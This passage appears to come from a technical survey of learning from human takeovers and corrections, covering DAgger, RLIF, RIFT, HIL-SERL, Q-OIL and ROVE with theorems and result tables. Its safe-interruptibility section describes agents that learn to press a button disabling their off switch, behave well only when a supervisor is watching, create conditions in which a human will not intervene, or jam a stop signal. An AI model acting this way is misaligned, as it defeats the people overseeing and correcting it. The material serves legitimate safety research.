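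- **Only after the agent fails.** The expert takes over only in runs that the agent failed on its own, and the program keeps only successes. In question answering, this was about as accurate as finishing randomly chosen runs and cost 30 per cent less.

Two or three expert turns were enough in question answering, while five turns worked better than one in a text-based household game. These results suggest that a correction can be worth copying even if the run later fails, and that filtering runs by success mainly affects cost. But the study filtered by outcome on only two of its three benchmarks, and neither was a software task. Li, Qiang and colleagues also kept incorrect submissions and still got good results, but they did not test a stricter filter.

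### The expert's mistakes

DAgger's guarantee compares the agent with the expert, so an agent that perfectly imitates the expert's mistakes counts as a success. On the toy road, the panicking instructor drifts half the time at the edge. A learner who always steers there is a better driver, but DAgger would record an error on about half of the learner's visits to the edge and train it to drift like the instructor.

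In software, tests catch only those expert mistakes they cover, so a patch that passes the tests but contains a security flaw would stay in the training data.

Copying a correct action can also be unhelpful if the agent cannot follow it up. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) points out that imitation discourages the agent's own valid solutions when they differ from the expert's. Like Valuemax in chess, its method gives more weight to an expert action if the agent, continuing alone, would do better after that action than after its own choice. The method improved on ordinary on-policy distillation in mathematics and coding, but it needs a reward to judge which outcomes are better.

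Unlike habits, random mistakes may average out if the agent can ask the expert repeatedly. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who makes a random error with a fixed probability at each step, and compare the agent's return with that of the same expert without the errors.

If a single error takes a run off course, few recordings show the later part of the intended route. With an error rate of 5 per cent per step, only 0.6 per cent of recordings remain error-free for 100 steps. The number of recordings that behaviour cloning needs therefore grows exponentially with the length of the task. In the proved bound, errors at this rate multiply that number by about 190 for 100 steps and by 32,000 for 200. An agent that acts by itself and asks the expert along the way can reach the later states without those errors, so the number of attempts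 it needs grows only with the square of the task's length.

These figures assume that the agent knows the error rate and what the errors look like. If it doesn't, Sriraman and colleagues still prove a guarantee for an expert who always intends the same action in a given state, provided the errors are not too frequent. For example, if the error is always the same wrong action, it must occur less than half the time. If the expert always takes the same wrong action in some state, the agent will learn to take it too.

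In their experiments, asking the expert worked much better than cloning when the expert was noisy, on both modular addition and school mathematics problems. The two methods differed little when the expert was nearly error-free.

### When asking the expert beats copying recordings

Even without interaction, the loss from cloning need not grow with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove this for an expert who always takes the same action in a given state. The agent must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, use the same policy at every step, and train with the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models. If the total reward is at most R, the loss after n recorded runs is at most about

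R · log(number of policies the agent could learn) / n

The length of the task does not appear in this bound. The older bound takes the error rate per step as given, but a longer recording also contains more labelled steps, which lowers that error rate. The loss depends on the chance that the agent makes a mistake anywhere in a run, and this chance falls in proportion to the number of recorded runs. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to the task's length. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can do better in general without further assumptions.

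That result counts whole runs, but *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) counts labelled states, because an expert can label one state without labelling the whole run. Its version of DAgger uses one expert label per attempt and then updates the agent. The method's bound is better than the one for cloning when an interactive label costs much less than R/u recorded labels, which is 100 if R is 1,000 and the recovery cost u is 10. In simulated robot tasks, the method often matched or beat cloning while using half as many labels, although the advantage was smaller on easier tasks.

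If the only reward in a software task is 1 for passing the tests, R is 1 and the recovery cost u is the largest drop in the expert's chance of success that a single bad turn can cause. If the expert can recover from almost any bad turn and u is 0.1, an interactive label is worth up to ten recorded ones. If one bad turn can ruin the task, R/u is 1 and this theory gives no reason to prefer interaction.

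Interaction can also help an agent that is too small to copy the expert exactly, as is often the case when a small language model learns from a large one. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* proves that such an agent can still match the expert's return if it can represent the expert's action values and ask for labels in the states it visits. If the agent has only recordings of the expert, being able to represent those values is not enough in general. In simulated control tasks, a method based on this result outperformed both cloning and DAgger, by the most when the agent's network was much smaller than the expert's.

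## Training an agent to avoid takeovers

An agent that imitates an expert's corrections can learn little from a poor driver, even one who always notices when something is going wrong. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) instead trains the agent on when the expert takes over. It argues that spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that copies this learns to brake at the last moment, but it would do better to learn not to get so close.

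### Penalizing the step before a takeover

RLIF stands for reinforcement learning from intervention feedback. The agent receives no reward for the task itself. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts while the expert watches. The expert can take over for a few steps, several times in one attempt if necessary.
2. The program gives the step just before each takeover a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0.
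3. The agent trains on all the recorded steps, including the expert's, to maximize its return.

The agent can learn from the results of the expert's actions, but it isn't trained to copy them. SAILR penalizes takeovers too, but its agent also receives the task's rewards.

On the toy road, suppose the learner starts by always drifting, and the flawless instructor takes over at the edge. The step before each takeover is a drift in the centre, so drifting there earns −1, while steering there earns 0. The learner soon steers in the centre and stays there, and its return without the instructor is 10.

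The learner is penalised for drifting in the centre, although the serious mistake was the one it was about to make at the edge. It still has no experience of drifting at the edge, so if a gust of wind pushed the car there, it might drift into the ditch.

### A good judge who drives badly

Luo and colleagues model the expert with two policies. The expert makes corrections using one policy, μ, and judges the agent's actions using the values of a second, reference policy, much as a coach can recognise good play without being able to play well. If the reference value of the agent's action is more than ε below that of the expert's own action, the expert takes over with probability β. If it isn't, the expert may still take over by mistake, with probability 1 − β. In the experiments, β was about 0.95.

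Their theorem gives a floor for a trained agent π̂ that triggers as few takeovers as possible:

J(π̂) ≥ max{J(μ), J(reference)} − ερ/(1 − γ)

Here ρ is the share of steps on which the agent acts differently from the expert or the reference policy, whichever share is larger. With ε = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the agent can fall at most 5 below the better of the two policies. The corresponding lower bound for imitation contains only J(μ), so it is low if the expert drives badly.

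The theorem assumes that β is above one half and that training finds a policy with the fewest possible takeovers. It also makes the strong assumption that the expert's policy and the reference policy both achieve this minimum. In the proof, the expert takes over whenever an action is more than ε worse than the reference policy's choice. If the expert's own actions are never more than ε worse, the expert's return is at most ε/(1 − γ) below the reference policy's. The proof therefore doesn't cover experts who are much better at judging driving than at driving.

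The takeover rule used in the experiments compares the agent's action with the expert's instead, so the floor can fail. Suppose an expert judges actions by the flawless instructor's values but always drifts. If the learner also always drifts, its action is never worse than the expert's, so the expert takes over only by mistake. With a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem's floor on the toy road is a return of 9, but the learner earns 0.9 alone. This counterexample is not from the literature.

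The guarantee holds if the expert compares the agent's action with what the reference policy would do. By the performance-difference lemma, an agent that never triggers a justified takeover then loses at most ερ/(1 − γ) relative to the reference policy, however poor the expert's corrections are. An expert who drives badly can therefore train an agent to drive well, but only if the expert judges the agent's actions against what a good driver would do.

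### Weak experts in simulation, and two robot tasks

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on a simulated robotic hand that turns a pen to a target position, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. The experts were programs of varying skill, and a separate value function decided when they took over. In the table, the pen scores are success rates in per cent, while a walker or hopper score of 100 matches a reference expert. The DAgger column gives the best result from DAgger and HG-DAgger, each tested under two takeover rules.

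| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | Best DAgger result | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 79 | 54 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 113 | 44 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 20 | 44 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 87 | 65 |
| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

With a strong expert, RLIF's advantage was small, and one version of HG-DAgger beat it on the walker task. With a weak expert, RLIF did far better than imitation. DAgger and HG-DAgger scored even lower than plain cloning with the weak expert, probably because the expert's corrections were worse than the recordings every method started from.

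Those recordings may also explain part of RLIF's success, because they came from strong controllers and the program labelled every step in them with a reward of 0, the best possible. On the hopper, RLIF scored 75 with a weak expert who took over at random, so the timing of takeovers carried no information about the task.

A further test on the walker weakened the expert's judgement by training its value function on worse data. With the weakest expert, the score fell from 103 to 67 with medium-quality data and to 34 with poor data. With the strongest expert, it fell from 109 to 86 and 79 respectively, although the last figure varied widely between runs. The weakest expert with the original value function outscored the strongest expert with either of the worse ones, so good judgement made up for poor control much better than the reverse.

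A person then supervised a real robot arm that used camera images to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm to spare, and took control by touching a 3D mouse. After six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes including pauses, the arm succeeded in all 20 test attempts, which is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent. In a second task, the arm unfolded a piece of cloth in 95 per cent of attempts after seven rounds.

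The operator in these tests seems to have timed the takeovers well, but other people's timing may be less reliable. RLIF did much worse with the inexperienced drivers in Xue, An and Yan's study, whose controls were also delayed.

### Several ways to avoid a takeover

An agent may be able to avoid takeovers without doing its task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, give the example of a simulated spacecraft that has to land. If the expert takes over only when the spacecraft descends too fast near the ground, the agent can avoid takeovers by landing gently or by never approaching the ground. An agent trained with RLIF stayed in the air.

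Suppose that crashing has a return of −100, hovering 0 and landing 100. The expert's takeover rule determines which of these behaviours tie for the fewest takeovers:

| The expert stops | Behaviours with the fewest takeovers | Range of true return among them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Crashing, hovering, landing | 200 |
| Crashing | Hovering, landing | 100 |
| Crashing and hovering | Landing | 0 |
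| Crashing and landing | Hovering | 0 |

Pronovost and colleagues use this range to define how informative a takeover rule is:

range = highest J(π) − lowest J(π), over all policies π that trigger the fewest takeovers

(They measure the average reward per step, which is the return multiplied by 1 − γ.) The rule is more informative when the range is smaller. If the range is x, every tied policy's return is within x of the best tied policy's, so when x is small, it matters little which one the training finds.

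The remaining policy can be bad even when the range is zero, as the last row of the table shows. An overcautious expert who stops every landing attempt precisely specifies the wrong behaviour. The measure also requires the true return, which the system's designer usually cannot calculate.

The geometry in the paper's title explains why policies often tie for the fewest takeovers. We can describe any policy by the share of discounted time it spends on each state-action pair. The takeover rate and the return are both weighted sums of these shares. The possible sets of shares form a solid with flat sides, and the policies with the fewest takeovers occupy either a single corner or a whole edge or face, which contains infinitely many tied policies.

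Pronovost and colleagues prove that no method of choosing among tied policies is right for every task, because whichever policy it chooses, another is better under some reward function. RLIF's learning algorithm favours varied behaviour, so its choice doesn't depend on the task. If we treat the lander's decision as a single choice between hovering and landing, it does each half the time, for an average return of 50.

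### Staying close to an earlier policy

The remedy that Pronovost and colleagues propose is to choose the tied policy that is closest to an earlier one, such as a policy cloned from demonstrations. Their method, RIFT (Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning), trains the agent to minimize the discounted sum of

takeover probability + ω × difference from the earlier policy

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. When ω is very small, the agent puts avoiding takeovers first and uses the earlier policy only to choose between options that avoid them equally well. In the single-choice version of the lander, where the expert stops only crashes, RIFT eliminates crashing and keeps the ratio of hovering to landing the same as before.

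| Earlier policy | Its average return | After RIFT | After RLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes 20%, hovers 20%, lands 60% | 40 | 75 | 50 |
| Crashes 20%, hovers 70%, lands 10% | −10 | 12.5 | 50 |

RIFT works well if the earlier policy already tends to do the task. If that policy mostly hovers instead, RIFT preserves this behavior, and RLIF's even split works better.

The paper's abstract promises a provable improvement over the earlier policy, but the proof concerns only the takeover rate. Since the new policy minimizes the sum above, and the earlier policy differs from itself by zero,

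new takeover rate + ω × difference ≤ earlier takeover rate

The difference cannot be negative, so the new takeover rate is no higher than the earlier one. It is lower unless the earlier policy already had the fewest possible takeovers. RLIF does not guarantee this. If it gives too much weight to varied behaviour, it can make a lander that crashes 20 per cent of the time shift towards choosing all three behaviours equally often, which raises the crash rate to nearly a third.

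The takeover rate and the return can fall together. Suppose the overcautious expert supervises the lander in the first row of the table. With RIFT, the lander only hovers, so the takeover rate falls from 80 per cent to zero and the average return falls from 40 to 0.

Pronovost and colleagues give one bound on how much true reward the agent can lose. RIFT in effect treats the logarithm of the earlier policy's action probabilities as a reward. If this differs from the true reward by at most x at every step, the agent earns at most 2x + log(number of actions) less per step than the best policy that avoids takeovers. With three actions, the logarithm alone is 1.1, so the bound guarantees nothing if rewards vary by no more than 1.

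### RIFT against RLIF

The experiments used a simulated lander, a two-legged running robot and a walking robot. A program trained on the true reward decided when to stop the agent, and a stop ended the attempt without correction. RIFT did better than RLIF in all three tasks. The gap was largest when the takeover rule was uninformative and the earlier policy was good.

Pronovost and colleagues also made the lander's expert slow or error-prone, then measured how often the agent succeeded without supervision:

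| Expert's behaviour | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the agent immediately | 62% | 99% |
| Stops it 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Stops 95% of good runs by mistake | 38% | 85% |
| Stops 99% of good runs by mistake | 59% | 61% |

Late stops make it hard to tell which action was at fault. RIFT can fall back on the earlier policy, whereas RLIF has only the stops to learn from. Mistaken stops harm RIFT more than missed ones because they also cut the run short, so the agent sees less of what would have followed.

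In another test, the expert stopped descents that an optimal lander would have made. The agents trained with RIFT learned to approach the ground more slowly than the optimal lander did, and some circled round for a second attempt. Neither the expert nor the earlier policy had demonstrated this way of landing. When the earlier policy had learned only from takeovers, it landed about half the time. Further training with RIFT barely changed that rate, because the policy contained no information beyond what the takeovers already provided.

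The comparison with RLIF is not quite fair. Pronovost and colleagues ran RLIF as a version of their own program with ω set to zero, and only with emergency stops. Luo and colleagues' agents also learned from recorded demonstrations and from what happened while the expert was in control. Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT only with a simulated expert. Its training runs lasted 2.5 million steps, so a person would have to watch for about 69 hours at the ten steps per second of Luo and colleagues' robot.

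### Learning as if takeovers would not recur

Sometimes a designer wants takeovers to have no effect on what the agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside, which is more important and earns a larger reward. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it indoors. The robot loses the reward for those trips, so it may learn to stay inside, even though the designer wanted it to go out.

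They call an agent safely interruptible if takeovers during training do not stop it from learning the policy that would be best without them. Such an agent neither seeks takeovers nor avoids them. Formally, the behaviour during training is

b(a|s) = θI(s) · μ(a|s) + (1 − θI(s)) · π(a|s)

This is the joint policy with a takeover rule that works only some of the time. I(s) is the probability that the situation calls for a takeover, and θ is the probability that the takeover then happens. The agent's policy π is safely interruptible if, for any I and any expert μ, there is a schedule on which θ rises towards 1 and

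V\*(history) − V^π(history) → 0

as training continues. The history includes all the past takeovers, but both values assume that there will be no more. A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time goes to zero.

### Why Q-learning qualifies and Sarsa does not

Sarsa, like Q-learning, estimates action values by trial and error. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching state s′, each algorithm moves its estimate of Q(s,a) towards a target:

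- **Q-learning:** r + γ × the highest estimated value of any action in s′
- **Sarsa:** r + γ × the estimated value of the action that actually follows in s′

If the expert takes over in the next state, s′, Q-learning's target stays the same, because it uses the highest estimated action value there. In Q-learning, takeovers affect only which states and actions the agent gets to try. Sarsa's target uses the value of the expert's action, so its estimates include the effects of future takeovers.

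Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence in a small example. An agent can earn 0.9 per step in a safe area, where nobody interrupts it, or 1 per step on a route through a second area, where a person may take over and make it earn nothing for that step. With γ at 0.5, the route is worth 2 without takeovers and the safe area is worth 1.8. If the person takes over half the time, the route is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay in the safe area, but Q-learning still learns to take the route.

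A small change fixes Sarsa. Its target can use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the expert took. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version is safely interruptible under the same conditions as Q-learning.

Those conditions are demanding. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, while its rate of random exploration falls to zero. It must also be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage such as ending up in the ditch on the toy road. The learning rates must shrink at a suitable speed, and the number of states and actions must be finite.

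θ has to start below 1 so that the learner can explore. If the instructor takes over every time the car reaches the edge, the learner never finds out what happens when it drifts there. So some takeovers must fail, even when the situation calls for them. In one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong propose, the share of failures can be 1 divided by the logarithm of the number of steps so far. After a million steps, 7 per cent of takeovers would still fail.

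In another schedule, the exploration rate and the share of failed takeovers are both inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits to a state. If there are two actions, both constants in the schedule are 1 and the expert always tries to take over, the agent has only a 1 in 2n chance of taking the action it does not favour on the nth visit. It would take that action ten times on average in about 270 million visits. The theorem concerns the very long run, and it conflicts with safety during training because the actions that the agent has to keep trying include dangerous ones.

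### An off switch that the agent can disable

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly could be made safely interruptible. Standard policy gradients are the main example. They make an action more likely if high returns followed it, and they measure those returns in runs that include takeovers. An action that often leads to a takeover therefore becomes less likely if takeovers reduce reward, even if it would be the best action without takeovers.

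Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested whether an agent learns to avoid being interrupted in a small simulated warehouse. To reach a goal that gives a reward of 50, the agent has to cross a square where it has a 50 per cent chance of being held until the end of the 100-step episode. Each step subtracts 1 from its reward, so an interrupted episode totals about −100. The agent can also take a short detour to press a button that disables the interruption.

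A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button that disables interruptions. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, ignored the button and took the direct route. Neither agent received a penalty for being interrupted, so A2C learned to press the button from the lost reward alone.

Rainbow's indifference to interruptions depended on the program recording the move actually made, rather than the one the agent chose. When an interruption replaced a move left with a move up, the program had to record "up". Had it recorded "left", the agent would have learned that moving left often leaves it stuck, and would have treated the interruption as part of the task. Abel and colleagues' blocking scheme resembles this second case, because the agent experiences each block as a result of the action it proposed.

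Ignoring disturbances can also make an agent perform badly. In another of Leike and colleagues' tests, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which 90 per cent of its moves were random. Rainbow drank it because it calculates values as if it will act as it chooses afterwards. A version with Sarsa's update learned to avoid the whisky. Similarly, if people will always carry the warehouse robot in from the rain, a robot that ignores this will keep wasting trips.

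### When a penalty for takeovers does harm

RLIF violates safe interruptibility by design. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) requires that what an agent learns from a given state and action not depend on whether takeovers occur. Under RLIF, the same action in the same state earns −1 if a takeover follows and 0 if it doesn't.

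Penalizing an agent for takeovers is harmless if the agent can reduce them only by behaving better, but it does harm when the agent can influence the supervision. On the toy road, the learner cannot affect the instructor's eyesight or controls, so it can avoid the penalty only by driving in a way the instructor accepts.

El Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars down. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, despite a small penalty for doing so. When Adam needs to brake on a snowy road, he can't. The cars have learned to create a situation in which he won't use his brakes, even though nobody disabled them.

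Making each car safely interruptible on its own would not solve this, because Bob's car also learns from Adam's takeovers. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose discarding the experiences that takeovers have affected, provided that the cars can detect them. They prove that the remaining data match what the cars would have seen without takeovers. Orseau and Armstrong warn that carelessly removing interrupted data can introduce a bias.

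Penalizing takeovers strengthens the agent's incentive to interfere with the supervision. If each takeover carries a penalty of K and the agent expects a discounted total of N takeovers, it gains by disabling the supervision whenever doing so means giving up less than KN in reward. With K = 1 and N = 5, the agent benefits from a detour to disable the supervision that gives up 4 in reward. In RLIF the agent has no task reward, so it loses nothing by disabling the supervision.

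Interference makes takeovers less informative because it adds bad policies to those that tie for the fewest takeovers. Suppose the expert stops everything except landing, but the lander can jam the stop signal. Jamming the signal and then crashing triggers no takeovers, just like landing, so the range of true return among the tied policies increases from 0 to 200. RIFT would help only if the earlier policy rarely jammed the signal.

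The expert can remove this incentive by taking over as soon as the agent tries to interfere, which makes interference one more mistake for the agent to avoid. This works for a button in plain view, but not for Adam, who is afraid to brake exactly when Bob's car is interfering.

An agent may also learn to behave well only when someone is watching. In another of Leike and colleagues' tests, the agent lost 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor was present and nothing otherwise, and it could see whether the supervisor was there. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut whenever the supervisor was absent. An agent penalized for takeovers could likewise learn to misbehave when it can tell that its expert is inattentive.

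The choice between the two aims depends largely on whether the designer can write down the right reward. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has done so, which means the agent has nothing to learn from takeovers and is safest ignoring them. RLIF and RIFT are for tasks without a reward, where takeovers are the main or only evidence of what people want. Many real tasks fall in between, with a reward that covers the job but leaves out some of the dangers. If the warehouse robot's reward left out water damage, a safely interruptible robot would go out into the rain as soon as people stopped fetching it.

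## How people actually take over from robots and test vehicles

RLIF's agent learned only from takeovers. In HIL-SERL, a later system from some of the same researchers, a robot arm also gets a reward for finishing its task. Luo, Xu and colleagues used it to train arms to plug memory cards into a motherboard, assemble a shelf and thread a timing belt over its pulleys (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A person watches and corrects the arm when it gets stuck or is heading for a position it can't recover from.

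### Correcting a robot arm while it learns

Before training, the operator steers the arm by remote control to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished task. From these examples, a classifier learns to recognise success in camera images. The arm receives a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The arm then practises by itself, and the operator can take control at any step with a 3D mouse.

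The program keeps one store of data for demonstrations and another for practice. The agent's own steps go only into the practice store, while corrections go into both. Each training batch draws half its steps from each store. If the demonstration store holds 5,000 steps and the practice store 50,000, a step from a correction is drawn 11 times as often as one of the agent's own steps.

The agent uses the corrections to estimate action values rather than simply copying them. It computes its value target with an action drawn from its own policy, the same change that made Sarsa safely interruptible in Orseau and Armstrong's analysis. Even so, Luo and colleagues warn against repeated long takeovers that complete the task, because these inflate the value estimates early on and can make training unstable. In their experience, the agent improved faster when the operator made specific corrections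 and otherwise let it explore.

They compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, which copies corrections, using the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers. These are some of the results from 100 test attempts per task:

| Task | Training time | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 100% | 95% |
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 100% | 79% |
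| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 100% | 41% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 100% | 29% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 100% | 2% |

HIL-SERL succeeded in every test attempt on every task, although 100 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. HG-DAgger's success rate averaged 54 per cent on the ten tasks where the operator made corrections.

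The corrections were essential for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the same learning algorithm inserted the memory card in 48 per cent of attempts and never completed the dashboard task. But it learned to flip an object in a pan perfectly without corrections. Luo and colleagues considered live corrections impractical for another task, in which the arm used a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower.

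Takeovers were long at first, then became shorter and rarer, and in the tasks shown they fell to 0 per cent of steps. The arm also succeeded when tested alone, which confirms that the decline wasn't just due to the operator becoming more tolerant. Under HG-DAgger, takeovers didn't consistently decline.

HIL-SERL provides little evidence about training safety. A separate low-level controller limits how hard the robot arm can push so that the arm can explore with random actions, and the takeovers mainly save time.

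### When people step in

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded how eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while HIL-SERL trained it. Each person worked on three tasks, and the 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, roughly 40,000 of them under human control. All eight were familiar with remote-controlled robots. They watched two camera views on a screen and took over with a 3D mouse.

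Simulated experts, such as those in RLIF's experiments, often take over when the agent's present action is much worse than an alternative. To check whether people do the same, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a reference policy for each task, together with estimates of the optimal values V\* and Q\*. They compared the moments when people took over with other moments on two measures:

- **Quality of the present action:** Q\*(s, agent's action) / Q\*(s, reference policy's action)
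- **Recent progress:** V\*(state now) − V\*(state k steps ago)

The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same whether or not people took over. But its recent progress was lower before takeovers, for every participant and every task. People stepped in after the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal or had slipped back.

Optimal values help explain this. If success earns 1 and γ is 0.99, a state 60 steps from the goal is worth 0.99⁶⁰, or 0.55. An action that wastes one step lowers this value by only 1 per cent, because Q\* is calculated as if the robot will act optimally from the next step on. A robot can therefore waste 50 steps without taking any action that looks bad on its own.

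Recent progress was still a weak predictor of takeovers on data that the researchers had set aside:

| Prediction based on | Predicted takeovers that happened | Actual takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Quality of the present action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Chance, at people's average rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

More than four in five of the takeovers predicted from recent progress didn't happen. The fitted rule, which looks back nine steps and has a threshold of −0.158, also suggests that people responded more to setbacks than to stalling. A robot that began 60 steps from its goal would have to slip back to about 94 steps away to cross that threshold, as it might after dropping an object.

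The study has other limits. It had only eight participants, all experienced, and the robot's starting position and goal stayed the same throughout each task. The paper describes participants intervening when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If their briefing used similar words, the briefing may have produced part of the result. Nothing in the simulation could be damaged, and people may behave differently when they have to prevent an accident.

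### How good the corrections were

Teegavarapu and colleagues used Q\* to compare the person's action with the robot's in each correction. The person's action had the higher value in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

They also converted the values into time. If an action leads to success in n steps, its value is proportional to γⁿ, so the logarithm of the value gives the number of steps. They divided the steps remaining after the person's action by the steps remaining after the reference policy's action. The average ratio was 1.91 when people demonstrated the whole task and 3.16 when they made corrections. Measured from start to finish, 83 per cent of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30 per cent left the robot further from its goal.

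All these figures depend on an estimated value function, which is probably least reliable for actions that the reference policy rarely takes. A person who picks up an object from the other side may get a poor score for a method that works. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people and the final agents often preferred different solutions, although both succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

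The ratio of 3.16 is also surprisingly high for single actions. One wrong movement should add only a few steps unless the arm is almost at its goal or drops something, so some of the apparent loss may come from errors in the value function. Such errors can't easily explain why corrections scored worse than the same people's demonstrations, unless the value function was less accurate in the awkward positions where takeovers begin.

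### What late takeovers do to the theorems

Many guarantees in the literature assume a takeover rule, T(s) or T(s,a), that depends only on the current state and action. But a person who responds to a lack of progress also considers the past.

If a person waits to see a trend before taking over, the performance-difference lemma still holds, but the limit on the loss at each step no longer does, because the first mistakes get through however serious they are. On the toy road, a car that drifts at the edge ends up in the ditch before any trend can appear.

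In Li and colleagues' safety bound, κ must be at least as large as the highest chance of a missed takeover in any state. If a person waits to see a trend before taking over, this chance may be close to 1 at the first bad step and fall only as the trouble continues. κ would then have to be close to 1 as well, and the bound may guarantee nothing.

RLIF penalizes the step just before a takeover, but that step may be no worse than the eight before it. The same action in the same state can earn −1 after a run of poor steps and 0 after a run of good ones. An agent that sees only the current state can't tell these cases apart, so it learns an average of the two rewards.

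One mathematical remedy is to treat the recent history as part of the state. The takeover rule then depends only on the present state again, but the agent has far more states to learn about. With a window of nine steps, the toy road's three states become up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories. The agent would also need access to that history.

Methods such as SAILR and TS2C avoid this problem because a program applies the takeover rule. Their guarantees depend on the accuracy of the program's estimates, not on how a person decides when to step in.

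### Rewarding corrections without rewarding trouble

Corrections are often poor, so Teegavarapu and colleagues treat them as hints about what to explore. Their method, also called Q-OIL, gives the agent a bonus for each step during a takeover.

A bonus for being under takeover could teach the agent to get into trouble so that someone will correct it. Suppose each step under takeover on the toy road earns an extra 0.5. A car that keeps drifting to the edge and being rescued gets its usual return of 9.47 plus bonuses worth 2.37, for a total of 11.84. It would earn only 10 by staying in the centre.

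Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of each action's value. The task estimate ignores the bonus, while the optimistic estimate includes it. For a step under takeover, their targets are:

- **Task estimate:** r + γ × task estimate for the next state
- **Optimistic estimate:** r + b + γ × task estimate for the next state

The agent learns to choose actions with a high optimistic estimate. Both targets take the value of the next state from the task estimate, so the bonus can't spread back to the steps that led to the takeover. On the toy road, the bonus would raise the value of steering at the edge but not of drifting there from the centre. The agent also learns by copying corrections, but this has only a small weight.

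The bonus matters less as training continues, because unassisted steps make up a growing share of the data. But if only the person has taken an action in some state, that action keeps its full bonus until the agent tries it there unassisted.

In simulation, performance was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 when the estimates were kept separate. With a single estimate, performance got worse as the bonus increased.

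Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six methods on two simulated tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Q-OIL did best, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the limit of 8,000 or 12,000 steps. At ten steps per second, 12,000 steps take 20 minutes, but Luo and colleagues trained HIL-SERL for at least an hour. The result therefore shows that Q-OIL learns faster, but it doesn't show that Q-OIL would still do better after longer training.

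These runs also tested simulated experts. The six methods ranked in the same order as with real people when the simulated expert responded to poor progress, but in a different order, which favoured HG-DAgger, when it responded to bad single actions. RLIF's good results in simulation came from experts that judged single actions, so those results may not predict how it performs with people.

On three tasks with a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50 per cent higher than the other methods', and it required almost 30 per cent less human effort. One person supervised the training. Two further tasks used a two-armed robot that started from a pretrained model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. The comparison method combined reinforcement learning with copying corrections.

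| Task | Success with Q-OIL | Success with the comparison method | Steps under human control, Q-OIL and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 50% | 0% | 18.1% and 25.2% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube | 70% | 30% | 10.7% and 23.8% |

The pouring result comes from only ten test attempts per method. Each method also seems to have been trained just once per task, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the gap.

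### Hesitant corrections on a humanoid robot

Corrections can be even worse on a robot that is hard to control. *ROVE* (2026), a study by XPENG Robotics and three universities, used a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, which an operator controlled with motion-capture equipment and a virtual-reality headset. When the robot was close to failure, a supervisor paused it while the operator copied its pose as closely as possible. Even skilled operators often began a correction by hesitating or pulling back a hand before making any progress.

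Training the robot with HG-DAgger to copy all the corrections made it perform worse than its initial policy on both tasks in the study, and it often became hesitant.

ROVE instead divides each takeover into an adaptation period, when the operator gets used to the robot's position, and a recovery period. A value function estimates how well the task can go from each state, giving more weight to better outcomes. Suppose half the recorded attempts from a state lead to a value of 0.2 and half to 0.8. The average is 0.5, but if the better outcomes have nine times the weight, the estimate is 0.74. ROVE labels the 30 per cent of action sequences with the highest advantages as good and the rest as bad, and trains the robot to tell them apart when it acts.

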